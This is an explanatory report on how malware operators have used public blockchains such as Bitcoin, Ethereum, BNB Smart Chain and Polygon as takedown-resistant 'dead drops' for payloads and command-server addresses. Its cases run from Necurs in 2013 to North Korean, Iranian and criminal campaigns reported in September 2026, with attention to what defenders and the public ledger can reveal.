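# Malicious code hidden on public blockchains: what was reported in September 2026

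## Malware, command servers and public blockchains

On 17 September 2026 the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis reported a 440% rise since mid-2025 in attackers' use of public blockchains to store malicious code or directions to their servers. Its report, *EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops* (2026), attributes most of the activity to groups working for states, including North Korea and Iran. Two other security firms' findings came out the same month. IntelFusions' *WordPress malware hides its C2 on the Ethereum blockchain* (2026) summarises research by Wordfence, which protects websites that run on the publishing software WordPress, into malware that looks up its servers' addresses on the Ethereum blockchain. The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026) covers a report by CTM360 on hijacked websites, in which attackers used a program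 on another blockchain, Polygon, to keep changing the machines that served their bait.

### Command servers and takedowns

Malware is software that someone plants on a computer, phone or network to steal information, passwords or money, or to take control of the device. It often arrives in stages. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025) described one such attack for Google's threat intelligence group, which had been following a North Korean operation against software developers. First, a small program, which may collect basic facts about the system, downloads a second program that searches the device for saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers then install a backdoor on the devices of the most valuable victims, which lets them run commands and copy files remotely over a long period. Security researchers call the malicious code that does the damage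 the payload.

Almost every step in that sequence depends on a connection to the attackers. The first program has to download the second, the stolen passwords have to reach the attackers, and a backdoor is useless unless someone can send it commands. The computer at the other end of the connection is called the command server, or command-and-control (C2) server. The attackers use it to send instructions and new payloads to infected devices, sometimes thousands at once.

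Raghuprasad (2026), in *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains*, calls this link both the backbone of a malware campaign and its most fragile part. Raghuprasad works for Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco. The link is fragile because programmers have traditionally written the server's address into the malware itself, either as a domain name or as the numerical address behind it. A researcher who gets one copy of the malware can then find the address that every copy uses.

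Several parties can act on that discovery. The hosting company that rents out the server can discard all traffic sent to that server. The registrar that sold the domain name can suspend it under its abuse rules. Police can seek a court order to seize the equipment or the domain. Each of these is a takedown, meaning the removal or seizure of a server, domain, account or code repository that attackers use. Security vendors can also add the address to a blocklist, which leaves the server running but stops their customers' devices from reaching it.

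Researchers sometimes also redirect the malware's traffic to their own server, which is called sinkholing. Infected devices then connect to that server, so the researchers can count them, work out who owns them and warn the owners. A good takedown can therefore identify victims as well as end the campaign, but the attackers keep any data they have already copied.

Attackers who lose a server can rent another within hours, but the devices they have already infected still carry the old address. To regain control of those devices, they need a place where the malware can look up the new address, and it has to survive takedown attempts by hosts, registrars and courts. Raghuprasad describes a decades-long contest in which attackers find new ways to stay connected to infected devices and defenders learn to counter them. Public blockchains are a recent addition to the attackers' methods. They are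 awkward for defenders because every takedown relies on a company or authority with power over what is being removed.

### How a public blockchain works

A blockchain is a ledger, or running list of records, that many computers keep at the same time. Machine Design's *NIST Report Explains Blockchain* (2018) describes it as essentially a decentralised ledger. No computer holds a master copy. Each computer, called a node, checks new records against shared rules and adds the valid ones to its own copy. If one node goes offline, the others carry on. The most important property here is that, in normal operation, nobody can change a transaction once the network has published it, according to NIST's *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), a guide from the US standards institute.

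Anyone can read public blockchains such as Bitcoin, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, and anyone who pays the fee can add to them, without asking permission or giving a name. Private blockchains admit only approved members.

The basic entry in the ledger is a transaction. Most transactions move cryptocurrency from one account to another, but a transaction can also carry other data. A person makes transactions with a wallet, which is software or a small device that holds an account's secret keys and uses them to sign transactions. The ledger identifies accounts by strings of characters rather than their owners' names, so anyone can see what an account has done without necessarily learning who controls it.

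Each transaction also costs a fee, which goes towards running the network. Fees vary widely between blockchains and from hour to hour, and they can be very low. Kojusner and colleagues looked at one malicious program on BNB Smart Chain that its North Korean controllers had updated more than 20 times in four months, at an average of $1.37 an update, or around $30 in total.

The program in that example was a smart contract. Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain that run when someone calls them and their conditions are met. Despite the name, they need not involve any agreement between parties. Developers use them to build exchanges, lending services and games that work without a company as an intermediary. Anyone can inspect a smart contract's code, because it is stored on the public ledger.

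A smart contract can also hold data, and its author can write it so that whoever controls the contract can replace that data later. Each update is a new transaction, so it doesn't break the rule that nobody can change a published one. The contract returns the newest value to anyone who looks it up, while the older entries stay in the blockchain's history permanently.

Attackers can use a smart contract to store a payload or a pointer, which is data that tells malware where to find its next instruction, payload or server. If a hosting company shuts down the server, the attackers rent a new one and update the pointer, and the infected devices connect to the new address. According to IntelFusions, the operator in the Wordfence case does this, updating the contract when a command server is lost.

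### Writing, reading and access providers

Unlike reading from a blockchain, writing to one requires someone to sign a transaction and pay a fee, and it leaves a public, timestamped entry. Chainalysis's 440% figure is based on malicious writes, each of which is a single transaction that puts attackers' data on a blockchain.

A device reads data from a smart contract by sending a request and getting a reply. This is free and adds nothing to the ledger. Kojusner and colleagues count this among the attractions for attackers, who pay once to post an update that any number of infected devices can then collect. Because reads aren't recorded, an outside observer can see every update the attackers posted but can't tell from the ledger which devices collected it, or whether any did.

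A request to read a blockchain still has to reach a computer that holds a copy of the ledger. A person can run one, called a full node, but it takes a lot of computing resources and a long wait while the machine copies the ledger. Very few cryptocurrency users do this. Most users' wallets and apps send requests over the internet to an access provider, a company or group whose servers let ordinary software read a blockchain. The provider looks up the answer in its own copy of the ledger and sends it back. The technical name is RPC provider, after the "remote procedure calls" that carry the requests.

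Google's researchers found that two groups whose malware used BNB Smart Chain, one North Korean and one financially motivated, also reached the blockchain through intermediaries. The financially motivated group used servers that pass requests to a node largely unaltered, while the North Korean group used services from companies that organise blockchain data for their customers. Kojusner and colleagues compare both arrangements to ordinary web hosting. They say the attackers might avoid running their own nodes because a full node leaves a large footprint of hardware and network traffic that investigators could trace.

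An access provider can see the requests that pass through its servers and refuse to answer them, but it cannot delete an entry from the blockchain or stop another provider from serving it. Using a blockchain this way appeals to attackers because it has no central point of control, but in these cases it still depends on companies with staff and terms of service.

### Why "dead drop"

The term comes from espionage. In a dead drop, one person leaves a package or message in an agreed hiding place and another collects it later, so the two never have to meet. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, left material in Foxstone Park in Virginia. He put a strip of adhesive tape on the park's wooden sign to tell his handlers that a package was waiting.

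Malware researchers adopted the phrase "dead drop" before Chainalysis did. They use "dead drop resolver" for an entry on a legitimate online service where malware finds the address of its real command server. In October 2025, Kojusner and colleagues applied the term to data that attackers had left in Ethereum transactions. Chainalysis now uses "blockchain dead drop" for the whole practice of leaving malicious code or directions on a public blockchain for infected devices to collect.

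The comparison with a dead drop holds up well. The infected device has no direct contact with the attackers when it collects the data, and many innocent people use the same hiding place. Someone watching the device's traffic would see a request to an access provider, like those any wallet app might send. The attackers don't need to leave a signal, such as a strip of tape, because the malware already carries the location and can check it at programmed times.

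Counterintelligence officers who found a physical dead drop in a park could remove the package, or swap it for a false one and wait. Investigators who find a blockchain dead drop can read it and watch for updates, but they cannot remove or replace its contents, because only the holder of the right keys can change what the contract returns. Chainalysis therefore sees the danger in how long a campaign can last, not in any greater destructive power, since the payloads steal the same things as earlier ones.

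An older name, EtherHiding, is also widely used. It dates from September 2023, when researchers saw criminals hide malicious code in smart contracts in a campaign that used fake browser updates. Many writers now also use it for blockchain dead drops in general. The technique is older than either name. *체이널리시스, 북한·이란 악성코드 블록체인에 숨긴 “데드드롭” 440% 급증 경고* (채, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that the operators of Necurs, a network of infected computers, kept the names of their command domains on the Namecoin blockchain in 2013, and that the operators of another such network, Glupteba, wrote data to Bitcoin in 2019.

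### What the attackers did not break

채 relays Chainalysis's explanation that attackers were exploiting the public, permanent storage that blockchains exist to provide, and that the cryptography of Bitcoin, Ethereum, BNB Chain and Tron remained intact. Blockchains use digital signatures to show that the holder of a key approved a transaction, and mathematical links between successive blocks of records to expose any attempt to alter an old block. An attacker could spend other people's coins by breaking the signatures, or rewrite past records by breaking the links. The attackers in these reports instead paid their fees and followed the rules like any other user, which leaves the networks' developers with no obvious flaw to repair.

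The first infection usually doesn't involve a blockchain. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, told Bloomberg that it often happens by conventional means, such as malicious downloads or supply-chain attacks, in which attackers tamper with software the victim already trusts. Claims Journal published Bloomberg's story as *AI Fuels 440% Surge in Hackers Using Blockchains to Aid Attacks* (2026).

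In the North Korean operation that Google followed, fake recruiters approached developers with job offers on professional networking sites, moved the conversation to a chat app, and set a coding test whose files contained the malware. Other candidates joined a video interview, saw a fake error message and downloaded the supposed fix. This second trick is called ClickFix, and according to The Hacker News it accounted for 47% of the initial-access cases that Microsoft's Defender Experts team handled in 2025. That figure covers all ClickFix cases, whether or not they later involved a blockchain.

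Malicious code on a blockchain does nothing until a program on some device fetches and runs it. Every node on the network stores a copy without being harmed, and owning cryptocurrency does not expose anyone to the code.

In the fake-update campaign of 2023, the attackers first broke into a legitimate website through a security flaw or a stolen password and added a short script. When someone visited the site, the script fetched more code from the blockchain, and that code displayed a false update notice. The attackers therefore used the blockchain after they had broken into the site but before the visitor's device was infected, and the visitor still had to click the notice.

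## What attackers store on a blockchain and what stays off it

The blockchain lookup can happen before any malware reaches the device, as in the fake-update campaign of 2023, or afterwards, when the malware uses it to find its server. The lookup is a short step in both cases, and the rest of the attack uses ordinary websites, downloads and servers.

### From infection to theft

Once attackers write their data to the blockchain, anyone can read it, but it sits among a huge number of unrelated records. To find the right account or contract, an analyst usually needs a copy of the malware or of the script that the attackers planted on a website.

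The infection begins outside the blockchain, with a doctored download or a hacked web page. The victim ends up running a small program that contains the location of the attackers' record on the blockchain. Defenders have decades of experience with this stage. Security software can catch the program, a website's owner can find the added script, and a researcher who obtains either can use it to find the record's location.

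Next, the program sends a read request to an access provider, naming the account or contract, and gets back whatever the attackers stored there. The request isn't recorded on the ledger, but the access provider and whoever runs the victim's network can see it. Raghuprasad notes that malware can load the reply, which is often encrypted, straight into the device's memory. A search of the device's saved files may then find nothing, which makes the outgoing request more valuable as evidence.

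After the malware reads the data stored on the blockchain, the rest of the attack happens off it, as 채 explains. The device runs the code it fetched or connects to a command server, and the attackers steal passwords and cryptocurrency account details or take remote control. Defenders can block or seize that server like any other. *EtherHiding*, an October 2023 analysis by the Tel Aviv security firm Guardio, warned that attackers might one day also use blockchains to send out stolen files and passwords. None of the accounts of the cases below mentions this. Attackers would have to pay a fee for every upload, and the stolen data would remain on a public ledger.

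A blockchain lookup can return either the malicious code itself (a payload) or the address of a server (a pointer). If attackers store the payload on the chain, they need one less server, because the device gets the code directly from the lookup. If they store a pointer, someone can take down the server, but the attackers can then publish a new address. Investigators can study any payload they find on the chain. They can also use a pointer to locate a live server, and they can read each new address as soon as the infected devices can.

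Encryption complicates this, but the malware needs the key too, so an analyst with a copy of the malware can often recover it.

### Necurs and Namecoin, 2013

Attackers first used blockchains to store pointers. In *The Challenges of Blockchain-Based Naming Systems for Malware Defenders*, Randall, Hardaker and colleagues name two properties that attackers want in a system for storing pointers: nobody can remove individual entries, and blocking the whole system would hurt so many innocent users that nobody tries.

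Older systems were either hard to block entirely or hard to remove individual addresses from, but not both. No company could block all internet domain names, but a registrar can suspend any one of them. If an attacker puts a server's address in a social media post, few organisations will block the whole site, but the site's owner can delete the post. Tor, a network that hides who is connecting to whom, makes individual addresses hard to censor, but it has few enough users that some organisations block all of it.

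Namecoin, launched in 2011, is a modified copy of Bitcoin whose main purpose is to register domain names ending in .bit. *How the Rise of Cryptocurrencies Is Shaping the Cyber Crime Landscape* (Eitzman, Goody and Valdez, 2018) describes everyone who registers a name there as in effect their own registrar, known to the system only by a cryptographic identity. The owner can change the server address behind the name, and there is no company to complain to.

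The Necurs malware was an early example of the abuse. It usually arrived as a spam email attachment and switched off the computer's security services, according to CoinDesk's *Trend Micro Report Finds Criminals Unlikely to Abuse Namecoin*. The security company Trend Micro analysed Necurs malware that repeatedly connected to four .bit domains. Trend Micro's paper on the subject dates from 2013, according to *.bit*, a post by abuse.ch, a project that tracks botnets (networks of infected devices controlled by one operator).

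Necurs used Namecoin only as a fallback. According to Bitsight's *Joint Effort with Microsoft to Disrupt Massive Criminal Botnet Necurs*, the malware first tried a built-in list of addresses. If those failed, it turned to other methods, including domain names that it computed and a set of Namecoin's .bit names. Computed names were already an established technique. Malware can generate hundreds or thousands of them on a schedule, while its operators register only a few. Defenders learned to work out the formula and register the names in advance, which they could not do with a .bit name that someone else already owned.

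Trend Micro's researchers were not very worried about .bit domains. Ordinary name servers, the machines that turn domain names into numerical addresses, did not recognise .bit, so attackers had to change the infected computer's network settings. Trend Micro's *Bit Domain Used To Deliver Malware and other Threats* quotes two of the researchers, McArdle and Sancho, who saw this as the obvious weakness because an alert administrator would notice the change. The company judged that .bit was catching on more slowly than expected.

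By April 2018, that judgment looked mistaken. Eitzman and colleagues listed 11 malware families that supported Namecoin domains, including Necurs and the ransomware Gandcrab. Sellers on criminal forums advertised .bit support, and one said in 2015 that registering a name cost less than a US cent.

Namecoin's lasting problem for attackers was that it had few honest users. Randall and colleagues cite a survey, done four years after the launch, that found meaningful web content behind only 28 of 120,000 registered names. They also cite a 2021 study of the numerical addresses recorded in Namecoin and a similar system, Emercoin, which found that at least one security service had flagged more than half as malicious. An organisation could block .bit altogether and hardly anyone there would notice, which isn't true of Bitcoin.

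### Glupteba and Bitcoin transactions, 2019

A Bitcoin transaction can carry a short piece of extra data. In September 2019, Trend Micro's *Glupteba Hits Routers and Updates C&C Servers* reported that the operators of the Glupteba malware used this space to store the encrypted domain name of their current command server. The malware could find and decrypt the name. After taking the malware apart, Trend Micro's analysts could do the same, and they published the server's name.

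Everything else about Glupteba was conventional. It infected computers through malicious advertisements on file-sharing sites. It stole browsing histories, cookies and saved passwords and sent them to an ordinary server. It also broke into MikroTik routers and used them to relay other people's traffic, including spam.

Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* explains that the botnet used the server address stored on the Bitcoin blockchain only as a backup. Commands and software updates travelled over normal encrypted web connections. When the main servers stopped responding, infected devices took the address from the latest transaction sent from certain accounts.

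Nobody can edit a Bitcoin transaction once the network has accepted it. When Glupteba's operators lost a server, they had to put the new server's address in a new transaction and leave the old one in place, so the malware had to look for the latest transaction. The blockchain gave the operators a fixed place for the malware to check, which no registrar could close. The permanence of each entry was of little use to them once the server it pointed to was gone.

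Investigators learned more from the old entries. Randall and colleagues note that anyone with enough resources can reconstruct what a blockchain naming record contained at any past moment. With Glupteba's keys, an analyst could read the server names in order, with dates.

When the Glupteba botnet returned in 2022 after Google disrupted it, one account with just 11 transactions served 1,197 samples of the malware, according to Security Affairs' *Glupteba botnet is back*.

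### ClearFake and a smart contract, 2023

The security researcher Randy McEoin named the fake-update campaign ClearFake in August 2023. Its operators turned to blockchains after the internet company Cloudflare, which hosted part of their code, blocked their accounts (Krebs on Security, 2023). On 9 September 2023, they created a smart contract on BNB Smart Chain. Guardio found that they first stored the word "test" in it.

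After that, ClearFake's operators stored code on the blockchain. The entries that Guardio decoded were short scripts that fetched the next piece of the attack from a domain the attackers controlled. The fake update page came from an ordinary server, and the program that stole the victim's passwords was a separate download. Krebs on Security described this as moving the malicious update files onto the blockchain, which goes further than what Guardio's decoded entries show.

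The operators used the contract to keep changing domains. Almost daily, when defenders blocked one, the operators updated the contract, which cost them 2 to 60 US cents each time. Guardio had counted at least 30 domains by the time it published. It had also found more than 500 hijacked websites in the previous two weeks, and the operators could change the domain without going back to any of them.

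Current data is easier to find in a smart contract than in plain transactions. Glupteba had to search an account's transactions for the right one. A contract has a fixed address and a fixed program that returns the current data on request. Both methods are about equally durable, since earlier versions of a contract's data stay in the blockchain's history.

A contract also puts much of the evidence in one place for investigators. Guardio could see when ClearFake's operators created their contract, every version they had stored, and the account that paid for it. That account dated from June 2022 and held just about enough money to create and update the contract.

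This visibility did not protect the victims. BscScan, a lookup website for BNB Smart Chain, had labelled one of the attackers' addresses as fake and linked to phishing. The label was meant to warn people who might send money there, and visitors to a hacked website never saw it because the script in the page did the lookup for them. Guardio found the contract still serving malicious code. BNB Smart Chain told Krebs on Security that it had blacklisted the addresses involved and built a model to detect similar contracts.

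### Smargaft, 2024

In *Smargaft Harnesses EtherHiding for Stealthy C2 Hosting* (February 2024), Alex.Turing and Acey9 of XLab, part of the Chinese security firm Qi'anxin, described a botnet that used a smart contract in a simpler way. The Smargaft malware looked up its command server's IP address in a contract on BNB Smart Chain. Its operator used the infected devices mainly to flood targets with traffic until they stopped working, and also to run commands and relay connections anonymously. XLab had never seen a botnet use a smart contract this way.

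The contract held a pointer and no malicious code. Smargaft was already on the device when it made the lookup, whereas ClearFake's lookup was part of an attempt to install malware.

The ledger also recorded the operator's tests, which began on 15 September 2023 with a $17.75 transfer and a first contract that contained a comment in Russian. The operator made a simpler second version the same day and switched it back and forth between a real server address and dummy ones. Testing ended on 20 September, and the working version went live on 27 December. XLab thought it highly likely that the author was Russian.

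Those dates make it unlikely that Smargaft's author got the idea from published research, because XLab dates the first disclosure of the technique to October 2023. The author may have copied other criminals, since ClearFake's contract had been public for six days when the tests began. The author may also have come up with the idea independently, since Necurs and Glupteba had set the precedent years before.

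Alex.Turing and Acey9 of XLab call this kind of pointer unblockable, partly because so many providers offer access to the blockchain. Smargaft carried a list of 14 servers to try, so losing one or two would not have cut it off. Randall and colleagues, who studied older blockchain naming systems, were more hopeful because malware has to go through somebody's server to reach a blockchain, and defenders can intervene there. XLab is right that nobody can delete the record itself. Having 14 servers makes access harder to block, but the list is finite and anyone with a copy of the malware can read it.

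### UNC5142: a campaign from start to finish

The fullest public account of an operation like this is about a financially motivated criminal group that Google calls UNC5142. Google gives "UNC" numbers to groups it has not yet classified. UNC5142 is easy to confuse with UNC5342, the North Korean operation against software developers that the Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen using EtherHiding since February 2025. Google's researchers link UNC5142 to ClearFake, so its later history shows what became of the 2023 method.

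*New Group on the Block* (Magee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) follows the group from late 2023 to July 2025. The group broke into websites that ran outdated or vulnerable WordPress software, apparently regardless of who owned them, and added a script. By June 2025 Google had found about 14,000 web pages with such a script. One website can have many of these pages, and the count doesn't measure how many people visited them or how many of those visitors ended up with malware.

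When someone opened one of the pages, the script in their browser read the group's contracts on BNB Smart Chain. The contracts returned the address of a bait page, code that checked what kind of computer the visitor had and, in later versions, the key to decrypt the bait page. The bait page was on an ordinary hosting service and showed a fake error message or a fake test to prove the visitor was human. It told visitors to run a command on their own computer, a trick known as ClickFix. Running the command started a chain of downloads that ended with a program for stealing passwords and other data.

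Google does not attribute those final programs to UNC5142. There were several, for Windows and Apple's macOS. Magee and colleagues leave open whether the group was distributing them for other criminals or collecting passwords to sell.

Much of this could be taken down. The group kept files on the sharing service MediaFire and the code-hosting site GitHub. From late 2024, it put its bait pages on Cloudflare Pages, a standalone service from the company that had blocked ClearFake's accounts the year before. Cloudflare's good reputation made the pages less likely to be blocklisted immediately, and the group could quickly make new ones. Through the blockchain, it could keep directing visitors from 14,000 hacked pages to whichever bait page still worked.

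#### How the method changed

In May 2024 UNC5142 was still using a single contract and fake Chrome updates. In November it moved to three contracts. The first was a stable entry point that the scripts on the hacked pages always consulted. The second held the code for dealing with a visitor, and the third held the details that changed most often, such as the bait page's address. This let the group redirect the entire campaign with one cheap transaction. Honest developers divide their contracts in a similar way so that they can fix bugs without asking users to switch to a new address.

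The group began encrypting its bait pages in December 2024, which made them harder for security tools to recognise and for researchers to study. In February 2025 it set up a second, parallel set of contracts. It also began storing the address of the first malicious download on the blockchain instead of in the bait page, though in one later series of infections it went back to putting the address in the page.

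Magee and colleagues estimate that a typical update cost between $0.25 and $1.50. The attackers funded their main account with about $66 and the second with about $152, which the researchers considered enough for several hundred updates. That holds at the low end of the range, where $66 buys 264 updates, but at $1.50 each it buys only 44. Either way, the money would have lasted, because the attackers updated their main contracts about once a month, and at times every two weeks.

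In 2023, ClearFake's operators updated what they stored on the blockchain almost daily, while Guardio's list of hacked websites had a little over 500 entries. The number of updates is therefore a poor guide to how many web pages depend on them, and an even poorer guide to how many victims there are.

#### What the ledger gave away

Google concluded from public records that the two sets of contracts almost certainly belonged to the same group. Both sets had identical code when they were created, and the money for both had passed through the same intermediary account, which was associated with the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. The main account received more funds on 18 February 2025, the day the second set appeared, and the group updated both sets on 3 March.

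Magee and colleagues warn against reading too much into the shared account alone, because an exchange handles money for many customers. The matching programs and dates make the case for a single group much stronger. Two sets of bait pages on unrelated domains would not have provided this evidence, and investigators might well have attributed the pages to two groups.

Google last saw an update on 23 July 2025. Its researchers had seen no further activity from the group when they published in October, and they could not tell whether it had paused or switched methods.

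## The campaigns reported in September 2026

By September 2026 Chainalysis had identified more than 15 campaigns that used blockchain dead drops. 채's account of the Chainalysis report describes three of them: a North Korean operation, a suspected Iranian one and a Russian-speaking criminal business. Other security teams published more cases within a few weeks, nearly all of them criminal. Several of these campaigns were already well under way by then. Google had been tracking the North Korean group's use of blockchains since February 2025.

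### North Korea's fake job offers

UNC5342 sends malware to software developers disguised as a coding test, a campaign that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls Contagious Interview. It was the first state group that Kojusner and colleagues had seen hide malicious code on public blockchains.

The group mostly targets developers in cryptocurrency and technology. It has created websites and social media accounts for invented employers, including BlockNovas LLC, Angeloper Agency and SoftGlideLLC. A coding test suits the attackers because candidates expect to download and run unfamiliar files. Antivirus software has trouble detecting the attack for much the same reason. *North Korean Hackers Refine Social Engineering Tactics* (2026), an AI-written and human-edited article from Basis Desk, reports that Jimmy Su, chief security officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, has warned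 that each step of such a test looks legitimate on its own.

In 2025 Google's researchers found that UNC5342 kept its malicious code on two blockchains. The candidate's download fetched a program called JADESNOW from a smart contract on BNB Smart Chain, and JADESNOW fetched a backdoor called INVISIBLEFERRET from transactions on Ethereum. The attackers could move that second download to BNB Smart Chain, where fees are lower, with one new transaction. Kojusner and colleagues thought it unusual for one group to spread its code over several blockchains. They suggested that separate North Korean teams might be running separate parts of the operation.

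The malware took saved passwords, card details and session cookies (the files that keep a user logged in to a website) from browsers such as Chrome and Edge. It also targeted cryptocurrency wallets and password managers, and sent what it found to a server and a private Telegram chat. Infecting a developer's computer may give North Korea both money and a way into the employer's network.

Some victims may never have answered a job offer. Kojusner and colleagues note a link between the group's BNB Smart Chain contract and a June 2025 supply-chain attack, in which someone tampered with two sets of widely shared software components, React Native Aria and GlueStack.

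Chainalysis reported the use of two more blockchains, Tron and Aptos. According to 채, a device that UNC5342 has infected first looks for directions on Tron and, if that fails, on Aptos. Both sets of directions lead to the same data on BNB Smart Chain, which the device needs to continue. 채 describes the data as instructions for the malware, while Basis Desk describes it as a payload. They probably mean the same thing, since 채 also reports that the attackers used the contract to deliver a program that steals passwords and wallet data.

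Tron and Aptos are backups for each other, and both direct infected devices to BNB Smart Chain. Blocking the devices' access to BNB Smart Chain would interrupt the attack, but the attackers could then post new directions for the devices to follow. Chainalysis therefore thinks defenders would have to act on all three blockchains at once. In late September, researchers reported a further route, through Ethereum.

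The attribution to North Korea is the firmest in this group of cases because more than one company has reached it. Nine months before the Chainalysis report, Crystal Intelligence's *How we proved North Korea's blockchain malware campaign* (2025) attributed malware embedded in blockchain transactions to North Korean operators. It built on work by the information-sharing group Ransom-ISAC, which had named the method Cross-Chain TxDataHiding. The companies may be describing overlapping activity, and firms in this field read one another's reports, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than fully independent findings would be. Google's researchers were confident about the country but, as their "UNC" label shows, had not settled which North Korean unit was involved.

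#### The money, and Binance

North Korean attackers stole more than $14.3 million in 18 months through fake job interviews and targeted malware, according to Basis Desk's account of a later Chainalysis post. The total comes from dozens of fairly small thefts and covers the whole job-offer scheme, so it isn't an estimate of what the group stole using blockchain dead drops.

The same caution applies to the much larger theft of about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance on 29 October 2026. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the intrusion began in June, when an employee downloaded a tampered tool. In September a second employee, a software engineer, interviewed for a fake job and downloaded malicious code. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

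The interview closely resembles UNC5342's work. However, TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a different North Korean group. Security companies define these groups differently, so the two names may refer to the same people. None of these accounts reports that the Binance intruders kept anything on a blockchain. Basis Desk discusses the theft and blockchain dead drops in the same article, so a quick reader could assume that the theft involved dead drops.

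### Iran's directions in Bitcoin payments

In the suspected Iranian case, the operators put directions to their command servers into Bitcoin transactions, which they sent to a famous address with historical ties to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. Chainalysis reportedly suspects a group with links to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence. Whoever holds the keys to that address had no part in this. Anyone can send bitcoin to any address, and the recipient cannot refuse it.

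In the Iranian case, the attackers needed a permanent location that their malware could always find, and a famous address serves that purpose well. The address belongs to somebody else, so its owner's identity reveals nothing about the people who use it. Glupteba had instead checked transactions from particular accounts that belonged to the attackers, so an analyst who found one had found the attackers' own account.

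UNC5342 did something similar on Ethereum, sending its transactions to a well-known account from which nobody can spend, which people use to destroy cryptocurrency. Kojusner and colleagues point out that the destination didn't matter, because the malware only read the data attached to the transactions.

#### What the attribution rests on

Bitcoin's ledger lets investigators trace the funds behind a payment, but the trail leads to a ministry in Tehran only if someone along the way can identify an account holder. Chainalysis therefore based its attribution on the ledger and four other kinds of evidence: the malware family, the decoding method, the timing and the servers.

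A malware family is a set of programs that share so much code that analysts treat them as versions of one program. If researchers have already connected a family to a group, a new version points towards the same group. Analysts can connect the malware to the ledger through its decoding method. If that method turns the data in a payment into a working server address, they can be fairly sure the payment was meant for that malware.

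Timing can support the connection, for example if a payment appears just before infected devices start contacting a new server. The server may also be known from earlier intrusions. No single kind of evidence would be enough, because criminals copy and sell malware, several groups may rent from the same hosting company, and two events can fall close together by chance. All four kinds of evidence are much less likely to point to the wrong group at once, though a careful impostor could imitate some of them.

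Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026*, a survey of state-backed and other persistent attackers, warns that many of them now rent malware or share tools, which makes it harder to tell who is behind an intrusion. A match between two malware samples may show only that their users bought from the same seller.

As with the criminal group UNC5142, the ledger shows which accounts are linked more reliably than it shows who owns them. Attributing the records to an Iranian government department requires identifying the owner, so "suspected" is the right word for that attribution.

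The description of the Iranian case mentions no victims or stolen data. The purpose may have been espionage, but that is a guess based on what intelligence ministries usually do.

### A rental service on Polygon

The third case in 채's account is a Russian-speaking criminal group that rents out malware and uses smart contracts on the Polygon blockchain to tell infected devices where their command servers are. One wallet manages many of these contracts, with separate ones for different customers or campaigns.

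The operator serves many customers, each with a separate smart contract. A customer who can't write malware or manage a contract can pay for both. Chainalysis concludes that small, less skilled attackers can now rent the kind of infrastructure that state groups use. Separate contracts presumably also protect the business, because if a defender discovers one customer's contract and blocks requests for it, the others still work.

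One wallet manages all the contracts, so anyone who identifies it can see all of them on the public ledger. Chainalysis also connected related addresses to the issuing of fraudulent crypto tokens and to clipboard hijacking. In clipboard hijacking, malware replaces a copied cryptocurrency address with the thief's, so a victim who pastes it sends the money to the thief.

All of this evidence is about the group that rents out the service. Its customers, whom the ledger doesn't identify, choose the victims and keep at least some of what they steal. The group is described as "Russian-speaking", but that doesn't establish where its members live or whether any government knows about them.

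#### Hacked websites in Ukraine

Polygon also appears in a case from Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA. The team found more than 100 hacked websites in September 2026, according to IntelFusions' *Fake Cloudflare checks on 100 hacked sites push a stealer* (2026). The sites showed visitors a fake Cloudflare check for proving they were human, with instructions to run a command that installed a program called LUNEXSTEALER. UNC5342 has used the same fake-fix trick, ClickFix, on job candidates.

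The attackers stored the domain that served the fake check and a setting for how the hacked pages should behave in a smart contract on Polygon or Ethereum. The script on each page read both every time it ran, so the attackers could update the contract once to switch off the whole campaign, quietly record where visitors came from, or show them the fake check. ClearFake's operators had used their contract to change domains in 2023, and these attackers added the setting.

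Even while the campaign was active, most visitors to hacked sites would have noticed nothing. The fake check appeared only to Windows users who arrived from a search engine, and no more than twice in 12 hours. A site owner who typed the address directly into a browser would have seen a normal page.

LUNEXSTEALER steals saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data and can download further programs. It also installs a browser extension that spies on the user. CERT-UA tracks the activity as UAC-0277, a case number that doesn't identify anyone.

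None of the accounts connects these attackers to the Russian-speaking rental service or to the hijacked websites that CTM360 reported in September. The attackers behind those websites also used Polygon, but it is a large public network, so two groups' use of it is weak evidence that they are connected.

### KREMLIN and bank customers

Elastic Security Labs' *The extension you never installed* describes malware called KREMLIN, which steals banking sessions. A session begins when a customer logs in to a bank's website and lasts until the customer logs out or the bank ends it. Because the bank checks the password at login, a thief who takes over the session may be able to act as the customer without learning the password.

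KREMLIN works through a browser extension, an add-on like those people install to block advertisements or store passwords. Chrome and several other browsers are built on Chromium, which includes integrity checks to catch unauthorised changes. KREMLIN forges these checks, so the browser accepts an extension that its user never installed. The extension then reads the addresses of its command servers from smart contracts on Ethereum.

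The hard part of the attack is getting the extension past the browser. The Ethereum lookup then makes it harder for a takedown to cut the extension off from its operators, but the blockchain plays no part in the theft itself. The malware's name doesn't show who runs it, and it certainly isn't evidence that the Russian government does.

### Malware that hides inside WordPress

In the Wordfence case, the attackers infected the websites themselves. Wordfence found the malware while cleaning a customer's site in mid-June 2026 and published its analysis in September. IntelFusions describes a program whose developers worked hard to keep it in place.

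The malware creates an administrator account for its operator and hides it from the list of users. It also lowers the displayed number of administrators by one to match the visible list. On some sites it takes over an existing account instead, so the number of accounts doesn't change. Whenever a real administrator logs in, the malware records the password. If the site's owner deletes the malicious file, the malware can restore it from a second copy. It also looks for other WordPress sites on the same server and copies itself to any it can reach, which is a serious problem on cheap hosting, where many customers share a machine.

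The Ethereum lookup adds to this persistence. The malware contains the addresses of three smart contracts and 21 access providers, and picks one of each at random when it needs its list of command servers. The website's server reads the blockchain, rather than the visitor's browser as in ClearFake and the Ukrainian case, and visitors may see no sign that anything is wrong.

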